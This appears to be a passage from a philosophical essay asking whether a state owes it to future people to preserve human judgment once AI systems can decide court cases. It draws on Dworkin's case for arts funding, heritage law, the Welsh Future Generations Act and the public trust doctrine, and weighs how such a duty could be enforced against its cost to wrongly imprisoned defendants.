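Many liberals object even to subsidies if the state grants them because it considers one way of life better than another. In "Can a Liberal State Support Art?" (in *A Matter of Principle*, 1985), the American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin denied that a government may spend public money on the assumption that looking at a Titian is worthier than watching football on television (quoted in Hume 2024, *Neutrality, Cultural Literacy, and Arts Funding*). He nevertheless thought a liberal state could pay for art.

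The Other Journal sets out his argument. A culture has a structure, rather like a language, that lets people find value in particular works. A painter can surprise people only if they share some conventions about painting. People are better off with a rich structure than a poor one, and nearly everybody benefits, including those who never enter a gallery. The living inherited this structure and have a duty of justice "to leave that structure at least as rich as we found it". The state may therefore pay to keep the structure rich, provided it does not favour any particular content.

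Judging seems to be part of such a structure. A word like "merciful" keeps its full use only where people show mercy and others can say whether they were right to. A state could keep this possible by paying for courts and lessons, without ranking a life of hard decisions above a life of taking advice. It would be a trustee for whoever comes next, whether Ruth or Hugo. Dworkin calls the duty one of justice, which suggests that later people have a claim to have it carried out, but a state can act as a trustee without settling whether they do.

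Dworkin's critics raise two difficulties. The first is that his argument supports subsidies only for high art, although he wanted to avoid elitism. A similar argument for judgment could end up paying for a few excellent judges while everyone else stopped deciding things. The second, from the philosopher Harry Brighouse, is that nobody can show in advance that a given subsidy will enrich a culture, so a citizen can reasonably doubt it. For judgment, one can at least test whether people can still decide a case and defend the decision, but it is harder to show a contented population that it gains from this ability.

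Hume argues that publicly funded art gives people ways of understanding lives unlike their own, and that even those who ignore the art benefit from living among people who understand them. Everyone might gain in a similar way from living among people who can explain their decisions. But Hume also requires that a policy serve its neutral aim effectively compared with the alternatives, and in the invented country the systems could explain people to one another at almost no cost. The argument for paying people to judge therefore succeeds only if it matters that the explanation comes from the person who decided.

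### Three duties that already exist

Governments already have duties to protect practices, future conditions and shared resources, and none of these duties depends on there being a victim. Three examples follow.

| Model | Who has the duty | What it requires | How others enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO convention on living heritage (2003) | Each state that joins | Keeping practices on its territory viable, especially by helping people pass them on | States report to an intergovernmental committee, which decides on international lists |
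| Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015 | Public bodies in Wales | Setting long-term goals and taking all reasonable steps to meet them | A commissioner reviews their work and makes recommendations |
| Public trust doctrine | The state, as trustee of certain waters and shores | Not giving them away, and continuing to protect the public's use of them | Courts hear lawsuits, which in California any member of the public can bring |

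The Convention for the Safeguarding of the Intangible Cultural Heritage covers practices including crafts, rituals and oral traditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Cultural Heritage* reports a common criticism that official heritage policy concentrates on objects and monuments, and so overlooks the continuing process through which people use their past. The convention partly answers this criticism because it counts a practice as safe only if people still pass it on.

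In 2009 the committee listed the building of wooden arch bridges in south-eastern China as in urgent need of protection. Master carpenters taught the craft to apprentices on site, but timber was scarce and few places still wanted such bridges. Filming a master at work could not have solved this, because apprentices needed bridges to build. In 2024 the committee moved the craft off the urgent list. The committee has little power over states that do nothing. About the worst it can do is remove a practice from its lists, as it did in 2019 with the carnival of Aalst in Belgium, after floats there displayed antisemitic caricatures.

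The Welsh Act requires ministers, councils and health boards to meet present needs without compromising the ability of future generations to meet theirs. One of its seven goals is a thriving Welsh language. The Future Generations Commissioner can review what a public body is doing, and the body must follow the commissioner's recommendations unless it has a good reason not to or finds another way to achieve the same end. The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, opposed a planned motorway near Newport but had no power to stop it. The Welsh government cancelled it in 2019, citing its cost and environmental effects.

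The public trust doctrine, which has roots in Roman law, is the strictest of the three. In 1869 the state of Illinois granted a railway company more than a thousand acres of the bed of Lake Michigan along Chicago's waterfront. The state revoked the grant four years later, and in 1892 the US Supreme Court held that it was entitled to do so, because a legislature cannot give up control of a whole harbour that it holds in trust for the public. If a parliament held its power to decide in trust, it could lend that power to machines only on terms that let it take the power back. The right to take it back would be useless unless some people were still able to make the decisions themselves.

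### What a duty to preserve judgment would require

The state would have a comparable duty with three parts. The first is to ensure that people still make some decisions themselves, since an official who signs whatever the system proposes gets no practice at weighing reasons. The official should reach a decision before seeing the system's proposal.

The second part is training that ends in real responsibility. Law students in the invented country could hold mock trials forever without learning what it is like to send someone to prison and face his mother afterwards. Like the carpenters, they need real work, so the state would have to match the number of trainees to the number of reserved decisions. A caseload of 20,000 a year would keep 50 judges in practice, but it would give 500 judges only 40 cases each.

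Third, the state would have to check regularly that people can still decide unaided. Airline pilots already have to show in a simulator, at fixed intervals, that they can cope when equipment fails. A judge could decide a difficult case without the system, then spend an hour answering questions from people who disagree with the result. The examiners should not grade her by how closely she matched the system's answer, because she could then pass by learning to guess it. They would have to use their own judgment instead, so the check works only while there are competent examiners.

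None of this would preserve judgment in ordinary life, where people exercise it most. Lessons would help, as would leaving decisions to small groups that have to live with the results, such as the parents at a school or the residents of a street.

### The people who bear the cost

Each reserved decision affects someone. Suppose the country reserves 20,000 criminal trials a year for human judges. If those judges wrongly imprison two more defendants in every hundred than the systems do, 400 more innocent people will go to prison each year.

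A policy meant to prevent a loss that has no victims would send 400 innocent people to prison each year, and it is hard to deny that the state would wrong them. The state can usually tell the people it burdens that they benefit too. A juror who loses a week's work, for example, may need a jury herself one day. But if the good is impersonal, a prisoner may not benefit from it at all. On Scanlon's contractualist theory, only the reasons of individual people can count against his objection, so the impersonal value of the practice cannot. Someone who gives impersonal value more weight should still hesitate, because making a taxpayer support something worthwhile is very different from making an innocent man serve a sentence for it.

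On the precondition view, the state can offer the prisoner a slightly stronger justification, because he has a stake in there being people who can owe him something. But moral life would not collapse if the country had fifty fewer judges, so his sacrifice would hardly be necessary.

The country could choose more carefully which decisions to reserve for people. The systems could establish whether a defendant took the goods, and a human judge could then decide what he deserves for it. Parliament could also rule that no sentence may exceed the one the system would have imposed. The judge would still exercise judgment, as magistrates do under a statutory maximum, and no defendant would serve longer because a human had sentenced him. But a judge might release a violent man whom the system would have kept in prison, and he might harm strangers, so violent crimes should stay with the systems. With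 shoplifters, the remaining drawbacks would mostly be that similar offenders received different sentences and that some shopkeepers thought the sentences too light.

The same approach is less successful in medicine. A doctor could write down her diagnosis before a system checked it, which would take a few minutes and cause no deaths. But if the system always had the last word, her mistakes would never reach a patient, and after some years she might stop taking much care. Real responsibility requires that a mistake can harm someone, so the country cannot remove the risk entirely. It can only look for cases where the possible harm is small or where those who would suffer it have agreed to the risk. Defendants who ask for a human judge should therefore come first. Decisions that a group makes about its own affairs are better still, because the people who decide are the ones affected, as when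 the residents of a street choose the design of their playground.

### A duty without anyone to complain

The main weakness of such a duty is that the state can neglect it without depriving anyone of something they are owed. A creditor notices when a payment fails to arrive, but if parliament gradually cuts the number of trainee judges from fifty to none, every defendant still gets an excellent decision.

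Existing duties of this kind are also hard to enforce in court. When campaigners used the Welsh Act to try to stop a council from closing a school in the Afan valley, a judge refused to let the challenge proceed, holding that the Act set only a general target and was not aimed at individuals. Germany's duty to protect people not yet born has no right-holders either. It came before the constitutional court in *Neubauer* because young complainants had rights of their own.

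One remedy is to let people sue without having been harmed themselves. Environmental groups used the public trust doctrine to challenge Los Angeles for taking water from streams that feed Mono Lake, and in 1983 California's Supreme Court held that the state had to reconsider how much the city could take. But a lawsuit can establish a duty without ensuring that anyone carries it out. The state set a target level for the lake in 1994, and thirty years later the water had still not reached it.

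Another option is to appoint a guardian, as Wales did. But a guardian without a constituency is easy to remove. Israel's parliament created a Commissioner for Future Generations in 2001, and when the first commissioner's term ended in 2006, it appointed no successor. A constitution could protect the office and its budget from an ordinary majority.

A third device would work even if no one noticed a breach. Each law that hands a kind of decision to machines could expire after, say, ten years unless parliament renewed it, and parliament could renew it only if a minimum number of people had recently passed the checks. Neglect would then immediately bring back the queues. Examiners would therefore be under strong pressure to pass everyone, so the guardian would need staff who could tell a good answer from a bad one, and the power to test people again. The country would have to recruit these staff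 from the small group of people who still made reserved decisions.
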